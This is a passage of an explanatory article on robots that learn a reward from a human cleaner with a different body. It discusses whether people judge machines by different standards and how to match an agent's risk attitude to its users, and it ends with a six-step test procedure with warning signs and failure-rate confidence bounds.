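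Tracking judgments over time would also help to separate the explanations. A gap caused by mistrust should shrink as people gain experience with a safe robot, while a real difference in standards should remain. A third test is to give both agents the same outcomes and risks and ask what each should do. The train dilemmas come close to this, so risk cannot easily explain the differences in people's answers, unless the participants doubted the story. These differences support a reward that depends on who acts, but only in the cases where they are reliable. Even then, the standard may depend on what people think the robot is. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), judgments of machines came closer to judgments of humans when people saw the machines as having more agency.

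A designer can ask people about the robot's behaviour without settling this, but needs to know how long the answers will stay true. If the cleaner is only nervous, the robot should work slowly at first, because frightening her is a real harm, and ask again later. The designer also has to decide which of the cleaner's attitudes to copy. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses AI agents that represent their users and should therefore share the users' attitudes to risk. Basu and colleagues' students seem to have had one attitude when driving and another as passengers, and an automated car should start from the passenger's attitude.

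### A short test procedure

Sinha and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect tests in simulation with a few real ones, grading failures by severity and continuing to test after the robot is in use. For a robot that learned its reward from somebody with a different body, that could look like this:

1. **Choose new tasks.** Include kitchens that played no part in training, jobs that the robot must do differently from the cleaner, and things that only the robot can do. *Warning sign:* the robot does well in the training kitchen and badly in one that looks much the same.
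2. **Plan with rival rewards.** Score each plan under every reward that still fits the evidence. *Warning sign:* a plan that is best under one reward is terrible under another.
3. **Show people the robot's plans.** Let them compare each plan with a slower one, a rival reward's plan and doing nothing, without saying which is which. Show the whole motion, including who is standing nearby. *Warning sign:* people approve of the clean shelf but object to the video.
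4. **Try the real robot, first in an empty room.** Then let people watch from a safe distance, pause it now and then, and ask what it will do next. *Warning sign:* they guess wrong or step back.
5. **Count serious failures separately.** Fifty clean shelves don't make up for one injured person. If nobody objects in 20 randomly chosen situations, the true rate of objections could still be about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 situations, the limit falls to about 5%. *Warning sign:* a good average that includes one dangerous failure.
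6. **Ask again after a few weeks, and after any change to the robot's body or tools.** *Warning sign:* people have stopped objecting because they now keep out of the kitchen while the robot is working.
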